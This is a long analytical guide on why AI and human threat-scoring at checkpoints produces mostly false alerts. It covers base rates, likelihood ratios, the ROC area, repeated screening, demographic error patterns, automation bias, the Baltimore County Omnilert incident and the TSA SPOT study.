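
The next table lists that result with others and shows how much an alert from each system would change an officer's estimate, starting from a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The systems looked for different things in different people, so the table is not a ranking.

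| Source of the alert | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Likelihood ratio | Alerts right at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericator, live | 15% | 21% | 0.74 | 1 in 13,600 |
| Human inspector in the same test | 53% | 34% | 1.5 | 1 in 6,500 |
| iBorderCtrl, people new to the model | 74% | 24% | 3.0 | 1 in 3,300 |
| TruthAI, as reported | 90% | 4% | 22.5 | 1 in 445 |

Odds also make it easy to add a second test, because its likelihood ratio multiplies the odds from the first. Two tests as good as TruthAI would multiply the odds by about 506 and bring a risk of 1 in 100,000 to about 0.5%. It would take four such tests in a row for most alerts to be correct, and a third of the threats would be cleared by at least one of them. This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated, but a harmless pilot who gets nervous during phone quizzes will probably fail every test.

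### How rare false alerts would have to be

A buyer can also choose what share of alerts should be right and work backwards to the false-positive rate. If an agency wants half of its alerts to be right, hits and false alerts must be equal in number, so b × s = (1 − b) × f. With a base rate (b) of 1 in 100,000 and a sensitivity (s) of 90%, the false-positive rate (f) has to be 9 in a million. TruthAI's 4% is 40,000 in a million, more than 4,000 times too high. If the agency accepted one right alert in ten, the rate could be 81 in a million.

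For at least half of the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate must be no higher than 90 in a million at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, or 1,200 in a million at 1 in 750. Better sensitivity barely relaxes these limits. At the lowest base rate, software that caught every threat could raise 10 false alerts in a million instead of 9.

Designers of software that detects intruders in computer networks have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson published a paper on it. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms at a rate of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. Even 1 in 1,000 is too high for a threat that occurs once in 100,000 cases, because it produces about 100 false alarms for every real threat.

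Innocent people can trigger alerts even when a system requires many signs to coincide, though some sellers will say they can't. Pollanen (2025) explains why in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, using the example of a system that compares each person with 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, which is practically zero. But a real system may flag anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, and the chance of that is 0.0226%. A city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts, which is 25 times the limit of 9.

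Requiring 18 matches would, by the same formula, reduce the number to about 5 in a million. More real threats would also get through, and Pollanen's calculation doesn't estimate how many. It also treats the indicators as independent, but signs of fear in the voice and body are related, so an innocent traveller who is frightened may match many of them at once.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

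Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more real threats. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of whether US agencies should use the polygraph to screen their staff, shows this tradeoff clearly. It considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. It then compares the results at two thresholds.

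| | "Suspicious" threshold | "Friendly" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Loyal employees who fail for each spy caught | 200 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |

With the suspicious threshold, investigators have to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed, and they can't use the polygraph to narrow the group because all 1,606 have the same result. The friendly threshold has a likelihood ratio ten times higher and classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and keep their jobs. The council called the choice between these thresholds unacceptable.

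It then applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, 83 to 98% of the suspects who failed were guilty, whereas 95 to 99.5% of the employees who failed were innocent. A detective can therefore truthfully report that the polygraph works, and a security office that adopts it on his advice can still get almost nothing but false alerts.

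The National Research Council found that the base rate matters far more than accuracy or the threshold. The odds formula multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, so the two have equal weight, but the odds vary much more. A better test or a different threshold might change the likelihood ratio by a factor of ten, while the odds before the test differ by a factor of about 1,000 between a suspect who is as likely guilty as not and an employee with a risk of 1 in 1,000. The council warned against taking its exact numbers literally, since they rest on a simplified model of how scores are distributed, but it expected their order of magnitude to hold for any credible model. It also noted that its conclusions apply to every technique of similar accuracy.

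That includes any voice analysis that agencies might add to the polygraph. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that declassified slides described tools that estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After she asked about criticism of the tools, the Pentagon agency that vets people for security clearances replied that its current effort to modernise the polygraph does not include vocal analysis, but that it will keep watching such technologies.

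### Moving the threshold, and what an average hides

TruthAI's reported figures would make it considerably better than the council's imaginary polygraph. The same simplified model shows what different thresholds would do to it. In this model, the scores of threats and of harmless people each form a bell curve of the same width. A sensitivity of 90% with a false-positive rate of 4% places the centres of the two curves about three standard deviations apart. The rest follows, here for a million people with 10 threats:

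| Threshold | Threats caught | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 240,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| As reported | 90% | 40,000 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Higher | 50% | 1,200 | 1 in 240 |
| Extremely high | 2% | 0.2 | 1 in 2 |

To make half of the alerts right, the agency has to let 98% of the threats through. It would catch one of the 50 threats among about five million people screened. The earlier 9-in-a-million limit on false alerts applies only at 90% sensitivity. Raising the threshold reduces sensitivity as well as false alerts, so the limit becomes stricter.

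Researchers often summarize a detector's accuracy by the area under the curve, a single number that does not depend on any threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless person. A detector that guesses at random has an area of 0.5, and a perfect one has an area of 1. The council's hypothetical polygraph had an area of 0.90, and in the bell-curve model TruthAI's is 0.98. A buyer may well mistake 0.98 for evidence that the problem is solved.

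The area under the ROC curve averages the detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but a checkpoint can use only the lowest of those rates. All thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 together contribute at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that catches 90% of threats with no false alerts and one that catches none until it has flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless people would therefore differ in area by less than 0.001 if they performed identically at higher false-positive rates. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million people would include about 10 threats. The first detector would catch about nine of them with no false alerts, while the second would flag about 1,000 harmless people before it caught anyone.

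An ordinary test can't distinguish these two detectors either. With 200 harmless volunteers, the smallest false-positive rate above zero that it can record is 1 in 200. Any estimate of the detector's performance at 9 in a million is therefore extrapolated from an assumed bell curve, as in the last row of the table, and real scores may not follow that curve so far out. A few nervous people could easily score far higher than the curve predicts. A buyer should therefore ask for the sensitivity at the false-positive rate the checkpoint can tolerate, which the area under the curve does not provide.

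### Where base rates come from

Nobody knows the share of attackers among travellers. The National Research Council concedes that base rates are "never known" in screening, but thinks they can be roughly bounded. One method is to divide the number of known cases by the number of people who could have been one. The council counted one major spy caught in the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, or 1 in 100,000. Because some spies are never caught and others never make the news, it also considered the possibility of ten times as many major threats as the press had reported, which for the FBI would mean 1 in 10,000.

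With TruthAI's rates, a tenfold uncertainty in the base rate only moves the share of right alerts from 0.02% to 0.2%, and either way an officer should expect the flagged person to be harmless. A buyer can therefore work with a low and a high estimate of the base rate, and needs a better one only if the two lead to different decisions.

Count-based estimates are most reliable for events that nobody can overlook, such as the bombing of an aircraft. Smugglers who get through leave no record, so arrests understate smuggling by an unknown amount. Attack counts also omit abandoned plans, so more people may intend to do harm than one would estimate from the number of attacks.

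The choice of target can matter even more than the counting. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising a Defense Department study, reports 43,434 polygraph examinations in 2011 and 3,903 admissions of misconduct in 2010–11, from minor security infractions to serious felonies. That is roughly one admission for every 11 tests. If the target is misconduct of any kind, the base rate is about 9%, and about 69% of alerts from software with TruthAI's rates would be correct. If the target is espionage at 1 in 100,000, 0.02% would be correct. A seller could measure accuracy on misconduct of any kind and advertise the same figures for espionage, so the base rate has to refer to the same target as the sensitivity.

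The base rate also has to refer to the same unit that the software scores. Kahan lists three airline crashes that investigators attributed to a deliberate act by a crew member: EgyptAir 990 in 1999, LAM 470 in 2013 and Germanwings 9525 in 2015. These could give a rate per pilot, but software scores interviews, and one pilot may have many. Suppose airlines interviewed 300,000 pilots every month, and each year one of them planned such an act for a month before attempting it. One interview in 3.6 million would then involve a threat. NEWSru.co.il argues that crew checks should be more frequent and come at random times. That would make an interview during the dangerous month more likely, but it would also add interviews of harmless pilots, so the base rate per interview would not rise.

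### The reply that selected groups are different

Sellers can fairly answer some of this by saying that few agencies plan to screen everybody, and that threats are much more common among people whom police already have reason to suspect. The criminal suspects in the polygraph example show that this is right in principle. The odds formula gives how common threats must be. With a likelihood ratio of 22.5, half of the alerts are right when the odds before the interview are 1 to 22.5, which means that 1 person in 23.5 is a threat. One alert in ten is right when about 1 person in 200 is a threat.

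| Base rate among everyone | Times higher for 1 alert in 10 to be right | Times higher for half to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 750 | 4 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49 | 430 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 490 | 4,300 |

An agency that looks for something fairly common, and has decent information about whom to check, might well manage the fourfold increase in the first row. To reach the last row, it would have to narrow a million people, 10 of them threats, to a group of 235 that still contained all 10. A method that could do this would raise the odds by a factor of more than 4,000, so the software's factor of 22.5 would be a small addition. Officers could simply question all 235 people.

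The groups that agencies propose to screen are much broader. The Yeshiva World reports that Israeli authorities are examining whether to require such an interview before foreign flight crews can land. More than 4 in every 100 of those crew members would have to be planning an attack for half of the alerts to be right.

Selection can also make the software less useful. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 60% of attackers and 20% of harmless travellers were stressed at the checkpoint. If officers perfectly identify and select the stressed travellers, the odds that a selected person is an attacker are triple those for travellers overall. A perfect stress detector would then flag everyone in the selected group, so its likelihood ratio there would be exactly 1. Real selection is never perfect, but whenever officers and software respond to the same signs, the software is worse at separating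 attackers from harmless people in the selected group than among all travellers. The seller's 90% and 4% come from some other group, so someone has to measure both rates again among the people the officers select.

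## Count how false alarms accumulate

A false-positive rate is measured per unit, such as a stretch of speech, an interview or an hour of video. The 4% reported for TruthAI applies to one interview with one person. But people travel more than once, and a system that listens or watches continuously makes thousands of decisions a day, so a rate that is small per interview or per decision can be large per traveler or per day. A buyer should find out which unit a seller's rate refers to before using it.

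### Sixty chances in one interview

Suppose software judges a voice in three-second segments, wrongly flags 1% of a harmless person's segments, and raises an alert as soon as it has flagged one. Vericator's live verdicts used a rule of this kind. Three minutes of speech contain 60 segments. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one segment makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of passing all 60 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 55%. The other 45% of harmless people raise an alert. For a false-positive rate f and n chances, the formula is:

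chance of at least one false alert = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With ten minutes of speech, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, so a longer and apparently more thorough interview is worse for harmless people. To keep that chance at 4% over the whole three minutes, the software could wrongly flag only about one segment in 1,500.

Requiring more than one flagged segment for an alert reduces false alarms. If the rule requires two, 12% of harmless people trigger an alert, and if it requires three, about 2% do. But a smuggler who tells a single short lie may produce only one suspicious segment and pass.

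It is doubtful that the errors are independent, because all 60 segments come from the same voice. Without independence, an average of 1% per segment could mean that anywhere from 1% to 60% of harmless people raise an alert. The figure is 1% if one person in 100 sets off the software with every segment and nobody else ever does, and 60% if nobody sets it off more than once. Finding where a product falls in that range requires counting how many whole interviews raise a false alert under the exact rule that the checkpoint will use.

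### Twenty trips, or five years of monthly checks

The same formula applies to repeated screening. At a false-alarm rate of 4% per screening, a harmless person has a 56% chance of at least one alert in 20 screenings. Someone who commutes across a border and is screened each way reaches 20 in two working weeks. If airlines interviewed their pilots every month, 39% of harmless pilots would raise an alert within a year and 91% within five years. If an airline kept old alerts on file and counted them against pilots, nearly every pilot would eventually have one on record.

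### Seven thousand cameras

For cameras, the useful unit is the control room. Baltimore County in Maryland gives an idea of the scale. Its school district runs a gun detector called Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). The update gives no count of alerts, so the rates in this table are invented:

| False alerts per camera | False alerts per day from 7,000 cameras | One every |
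|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 7,000 | 12 seconds |
| 1 a month | 233 | 6 minutes |
| 1 a year | 19 | 75 minutes |

To achieve the rate in the last row, software that classifies the picture once a second could make only one mistake in about 31 million decisions. The 17 cameras in Cannes initially produced around 168 alarms per camera per day.

A small pilot makes false alarms seem manageable. Four cameras that each produce one false alert a month would interrupt staff about once a week. At the same rate, 7,000 cameras would need someone monitoring alerts around the clock.

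### When the errors follow the person

The calculation for 20 trips assumed that every harmless traveller runs the same 4% risk each time. But if the software reacts to a stammer, an accent or a stiff hip, the same trait can cause an error on every trip. The next table compares three groups of harmless travellers, each with an average false-positive rate of 4%.

| How the errors fall | Travellers with at least one alert in 20 trips | Who has the alerts |
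|---|---|---|
| Evenly, at random | 56% | Everyone, 0.8 on average |
| Unevenly: 1 traveller in 20 has a 50% risk, the rest 1.6% | 31% | 10 on average for the 1 in 20, 0.3 for the rest |
| Always on the same people | 4% | 20 each for 4 people in 100, none for the rest |

Further down the table, fewer people have any trouble, but the checkpoint becomes unusable for those who do. The overall rate is 4% in all three rows, so a tester can tell them apart by screening the same harmless people on two different days. If the errors are random, about 4% of those who raised an alert on the first day will raise one on the second. If 60% do, the software is responding to something consistent about those people.

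Group differences of this kind are well documented in speech and video software, although none of the works below tested a threat score. *CO-VADA* (2025), a paper on making emotion recognition fairer, summarises earlier findings that speech software does worse on some accents and dialects, children, elderly people, and speakers with disorders such as dysarthria, which slurs speech.

*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) audited two commercial speech models, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, on spoken comprehension questions. The models answered 93.8% and 94.6% correctly for General American voices, but 88.1% and 89.8% for Mandarin-accented ones, so the share of wrong answers nearly doubled. If a threat score's false-positive rate rose by the same ratio, a 4% rate would become 7.6% for the accented group, and the chance of at least one false alert in 20 trips would rise from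 56% to 79%. The models also recognised expressiveness 5 to 6 points better in female voices.

A buyer can't infer from one product's errors which group a second product will wrongly flag more often, even if both do the same job. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) compared programs that detect artificial voices. One wrongly rejected 35.8% of genuine male speakers and 27.9% of genuine female ones. Another wrongly rejected women more often than men, by 8.6 percentage points, and in a third the gap was under one point.

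Products that turn speech into text and analyse the words may also raise more false alarms for speakers of some dialects. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion software on tweets in African American Vernacular English and in General American English, using labels from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. One popular program, SpanEmo, had a false-positive rate for anger of 25% on General American tweets and 60% on those in the dialect. The study used written posts, so it did not test the effect of pitch or loudness, but its results are relevant to any system that uses a transcript to help decide whether somebody sounds hostile.

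Pose estimation has errors of its own, mostly involving kinds of bodies that were missing from the training images. According to *AJAHR* (2025), a paper on estimating the posture of people with amputations, a survey of 704 public movement datasets found none that showed disabled people playing sports or doing everyday tasks. Models trained on such data tend to predict limbs that aren't there. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the standard labelling scheme, which cannot record that a person with a prosthetic arm lacks an elbow and a wrist, so both joints are placed somewhere on the device. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) tested popular pose models on wheelchair users and found that all of them had the most difficulty with the knees, ankles and head, probably because the chair or other parts of the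 body hid them from the camera.

How often a misplaced wrist causes an alert depends on the system's next step. A rule that labels gestures by the distances between joints will use the invented wrist position as if it were real, and the error will be much the same every time that person passes the camera.

### What a second check removes

Testing everyone who raises an alert a second time reduces false alarms only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If both tests have a false-positive rate of 4% and their errors are independent, 4% of 4%, or 0.16%, of harmless travellers fail both. Among a million harmless travellers, that reduces the number of false alerts from 40,000 to 1,600. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 40,000 remain.

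The uneven group from the table falls in between. About 1.3% of travellers fail twice, roughly 12,700 in a million, and 12,500 of them belong to the one in 20 with a 50% risk of failing each test. This 5% of travellers makes up 63% of those who fail the first test and 98% of those who fail both. An officer who sees only double failures may conclude that the system is consistent, when the second check has filtered out nearly everyone except the people the software cannot assess reliably.

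An independent second test isn't free either. If each test catches 90% of threats and an alert requires both, the pair catches 81%.

A voice analyser followed by an interviewer who looks for nervousness is close to the fully dependent case, since both will probably flag a traveller with a stammer as tense. Searching her bag or phoning her hotel doesn't depend on how she sounds. The buyer should therefore ask how many of the harmless people who failed the first check also failed the second, a number sellers don't usually offer.

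### The staff hours

Somebody has to deal with each alert that remains. At airports, the usual follow-up for a suspicious bag is a test for traces of explosives and a search by hand, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Suppose a comparable check of a person takes one officer ten minutes. That figure is an assumption, and a buyer should replace it with a timed one. The workload is then:

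staff hours = people screened × share who raise an alert × minutes per check × officers per check / 60

An airport that screens 30,000 people a day with a 4% alert rate must do 1,200 checks a day, which take 200 staff hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. An independent second test with the same alert rate would cut the staff time to 8 hours. In the uneven case it would fall to 64 hours, and with a fully dependent test it would stay at 200. If one traveller in 100,000 is a threat and the software catches 90% of them, officers using one test spend about 740 hours on checks for each threat the software flags, whether or not they find it.

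Daily totals also don't show the queues that form when alerts arrive close together. A flight with 300 passengers produces 12 alerts within a few minutes, and one officer needs two hours to clear them.

Camera alerts take less time to review, but there are more of them. In a case described below, three people reviewed a picture from a Baltimore County school and cancelled the alert within two minutes. If every alert took three people two minutes, one false alert per camera per month would take the district about 23 staff hours a day.

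### Searchers who have learned to expect nothing

Officers who follow up these alerts nearly always find that the person is harmless, and rarely finding a target changes how people search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target among other objects. When the researchers cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

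*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that the true average is lower. Most of the experiments used targets in 2 to 5% of trials. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one in 4,400 travellers flagged by TruthAI would be a threat, which is far below that range. Larger drops in frequency went with larger shifts, so the real effect could well be worse, but these experiments can't provide an exact miss rate.

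Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Checkpoint officers get one-sided feedback because they repeatedly open bags and find nothing, but nobody tells them about the threats they missed.

The low-prevalence effect occurs in trained radiologists and US airport screeners and is hard to eliminate, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having people answer more slowly and search in pairs. The only one that worked was short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback, but it also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

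When officers miss threats that the software has flagged, they lower the sensitivity of the whole system, which is what a buyer is paying for. Software with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of 10 threats. If officers miss 7% of those 9, they find about eight, and if they miss 30%, they find about six. Sellers' sensitivity figures usually cover only the software's alerts and leave out the threats that officers miss afterward.

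### Ignoring the machine and deferring to it

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low to minimise misses, and most alarms then turn out to be false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises the "cry wolf effect" that tends to follow, in which operators trust the alarm less and respond more slowly and less often. The falling number of acknowledgements at Willesden Green fits this pattern. In November 2026 a Pennsylvania high school that had agreed to help train a weapon detector switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

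Research on how people respond to false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of warnings in cars, found that people ignored warnings that included false alarms whether the system was fairly reliable or not. It also lists simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. A buyer can't assume that staff will ignore alarms in proportion to how often they are false.

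People also make the opposite mistake and accept a machine's answer against their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms and gave them a deliberately wrong AI suggestion for 12. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings by inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

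Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. At most checkpoints, a screener can accept an alert by following the procedure, but one who overrides it has to write an explanation and take the blame if something happens.

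Some evidence suggests that people with relevant expertise are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested specialists on tasks from their own work, and among the studies that did find the bias, it was much weaker in those that tested specialists this way. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point did a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. They were less prone to over-trusting or rejecting the algorithm than members of the public who had done the same task. However, the cadets were answering a 12-minute survey, with no queue of people waiting.

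Kahn and colleagues also describe a case of the reverse error. In 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and shot the plane down.

Whether staff ignore alerts or defer to them probably depends on how accurate the system has been so far. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, raising the threshold until alerts are rare and mostly right would make staff more likely to act on the wrong ones. Raising it is still worthwhile in most places, but each remaining false alert may do more damage than one did before.

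### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged something in the hands of 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School as a possible gun. It was a bag of Doritos. Omnilert is an object detector, not a system that scores behaviour or intent, and the school district stresses that all alerts are "based on objects, not individuals". The case belongs here because of what people did with the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools published this timeline:

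| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

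Three people correctly assessed the picture within two minutes, so the review stage worked. Armed police still came after the principal passed on an alert that had already been cancelled. At some point between 7:17 and 7:23, the report changed from a possible object in a picture to a person with a weapon, and the officers on their way had no reason to doubt it.

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint that four students filed in November 2026. According to the complaint, at least six police cars then pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards Allen and three friends who were waiting for a ride home after football practice. The officers handcuffed and searched all four. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem."

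According to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the complaint also alleges that the system reported a 90% probability of a gun and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. A court has yet to test these allegations. If the 90% figure is right, it was presumably the software's confidence that one picture showed a gun. The share of such alerts that turn out to be guns could be far lower, because guns so rarely appear in front of school cameras.

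The Banner reported that the district and the company said the technology had worked as intended. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting and other problems with the image but declined to share it. Allen, who had seen the image when police showed it to him, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." His grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part, since all four students are Black. That can't be determined from one image, but the district could answer the question by publishing the number of false alerts and the number of students in each racial group.

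Defenders of these systems also cite successes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a detection system in one district that identified six real firearms. A Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes. Neither account includes a count of false alerts. Hoodline (2025) reported another false alarm within weeks at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County.

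The district responded with reminders in the annual training. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's case page, *Omnilert*, the students want more, including a court order that bars the county and its schools from using such a system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Even rare lapses in those procedures would add up across 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced one false alert a month, and police acted on one in 1,000 of those alerts despite its cancellation, they would respond to a gun that isn't there about every four days.

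A system that scores voices or movement would be harder to run safely under the same procedures. The Kenwood reviewers could cancel the alert because it included a picture of the object that triggered it. If a system gave a tense voice a high threat score, reviewers could replay the recording, but they could not tell from it whether the speaker was dangerous.

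## Learn from the largest checkpoint field study

The largest trial of threat scoring on real travellers took place at US airports. In SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers, not software, watched the queues and gave passengers points for behaviour on a checklist. The trial therefore doesn't show how well microphones or cameras measure anything. But the officers looked for stress, fear and deception, as many products do, and the base rates of threats were the same. The trial also shows how field results can mislead even when every passenger is real.

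### A checklist with two thresholds

TSA piloted the method at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004 to test whether officers could carry it out, not whether it worked. In 2007 it created a separate job of behaviour detection officer and expanded the programme to 42 airports. By 2012 about 3,000 of these officers worked at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million. TSA said it derived SPOT from programmes used elsewhere, particularly by the Israeli airline El Al, but GAO noted in 2010 that El Al's officers interviewed every passenger and did not use points.

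SPOT's 2011 rules listed 94 signs, each worth a set number of points. TSA kept the list secret, though GAO later said that a revised version included how a person swallows and how far their eyes are open. Two officers watched the queue together, spending less than 30 seconds on the average passenger. When a passenger's points passed a threshold, the officers referred that person for a pat-down and a bag search. Meanwhile, they talked with the passenger and kept adding points. If the total passed a second, higher threshold, or if they found something like a false passport, they called the police. The point total was a threat score, and each referral was the response to an alert. According to TSA, a referral took 13 minutes on average.

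### What "nine times" implies

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, hired the research organisation AIR to test the checklist. For eleven months from December 2009, officers at 43 airports searched 71,589 passengers chosen at random. At set times, officers were to select the first person to pass a marker at the queue entrance, regardless of score. AIR compared these passengers with 23,265 others whom officers had picked for their behaviour at the same airports in the same months.

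Willis (2011), the department's manager for the research, presented the results to Congress in *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*. Among randomly selected passengers, police arrested about 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 2,000 carried fraudulent documents, and 1 in 750 carried a serious prohibited or illegal item, including fraudulent documents. The rate for any of these outcomes was also 1 in 750. The random searches estimate the base rate without relying on officers' judgement about whom to search.

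Willis called a passenger with any of these outcomes "high-risk" and reported that behaviour selection was nine times as likely as random selection to identify one. He did not state what share of selected passengers were high-risk, but it can be calculated from his figures. Nine times the random rate of 1 in 750 is about 1 in 83, which would be about 280 of the 23,265 passengers whom officers picked, compared with about 95 of the 71,589 random passengers.

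Taken at face value, this is a likelihood ratio of about 9, well above the 3.0 for iBorderCtrl on people new to its model. Even so, about 82 of every 83 people searched had nothing the study counted as high-risk. Most of the rest had drugs, false papers or trouble with the police. AIR had no attackers in its data, so it could not measure how well the screening detects them. If the ratio of 9 also held for attackers, and 1 in 100,000 passengers were an attacker, about 1 in 11,000 selected passengers would be an attacker.

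The ninefold figure also doesn't show how many high-risk passengers officers missed. Between 2004 and 2008, about 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports, and officers referred 1 in 13,000 of them. If high-risk passengers were nine times as likely as others to be referred, officers referred roughly 1 in 1,500 high-risk passengers. This estimate is rough because some passengers board connecting flights without passing a checkpoint again, and officers did not watch every queue. Better coverage would raise the share of high-risk passengers referred, but from a very low level.

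Willis also told Congress that officers had needed to engage 50,000 fewer travellers than with random selection, but that figure is just the difference between the two sample sizes. SPOT does even better in a fairer comparison, since random selection would have needed about 209,000 searches to find as many high-risk people. But SPOT officers spent far more time watching than searching, and in 2011 and 2012 they averaged one referral per 100 hours of work. Finding one high-risk person took 83 referrals, or about 8,500 officer hours. Random selection would take about 325 officer hours, with two officers spending 13 minutes on each of 750 passengers. Behaviour selection therefore bothered fewer passengers but used perhaps 26 times as much staff time. To justify that time, it would have to find or deter people whom random searches would not.

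### Why nine may be too high

GAO obtained the study's data for its 2013 audit and concluded that the comparison could not show whether SPOT worked. It objected to how the two groups of passengers were chosen and treated.

AIR had proposed a random sample drawn from 143 airports. TSA instead used 43 airports whose local officials chose to take part, and let their managers choose which checkpoints would search random passengers, and when. Airports with keen, well-trained officers may have been more likely to volunteer, in which case the result would make the programme look better than it was at the other airports. A manager could also have scheduled random searches for quiet hours when few passengers had anything to hide. GAO showed that the results do not generalise to the programme as a whole, but did not show that either of these things happened.

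The study began with 24 airports and added 18 in July 2010, when it was short of random passengers. As a result, 61% of the random passengers passed through between July and September, compared with 33% of those picked for their behaviour. If summer crowds contain more families and fewer smugglers, the random group will look safer for reasons unrelated to the checklist. This can explain only part of the checklist's advantage. Even if the checklist were worthless and nobody had been high-risk in those three months, it would have appeared 1.7 times better than chance, rather than nine times, because 39% of the random passengers and 67% of the others came from the other months.

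A more serious problem is that officers knew which passengers had been selected at random. They might have expected these people to be harmless and searched them less carefully. This would be verification bias, which occurs when people with an alert are checked more thoroughly than people without one. If officers found everything that the behaviour-selected passengers carried but only half of what the randomly selected ones carried, a true 4.5-fold advantage would look ninefold. The base rate of 1 in 750 would also be too low.

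Some officers did not select at random either. At one airport they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. AIR sent monitors to only 17 of the 43 airports, and to nine of those only in the last two months, too late to correct much. The monitors found that some local officials excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. These passengers were potentially lower-risk, so leaving them out would have made the random group look more dangerous and SPOT's checklist look less effective.

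The points system made passengers picked for behaviour more likely to meet the police than those picked at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers search a passenger at 5 points and call the police at 8. Someone picked for behaviour starts the search with at least 5 points and needs at most 3 more. Only about 8% of random passengers showed any sign on the list, so nearly all of them started with none and needed 8. If a typical passenger from each group earns 3 points for nervousness during the search, officers call the police only for the one picked for behaviour. If both have an old warrant, the police will discover only that passenger's. This inflates the arrest rate of the behaviour-selected group even if the checklist has no value.

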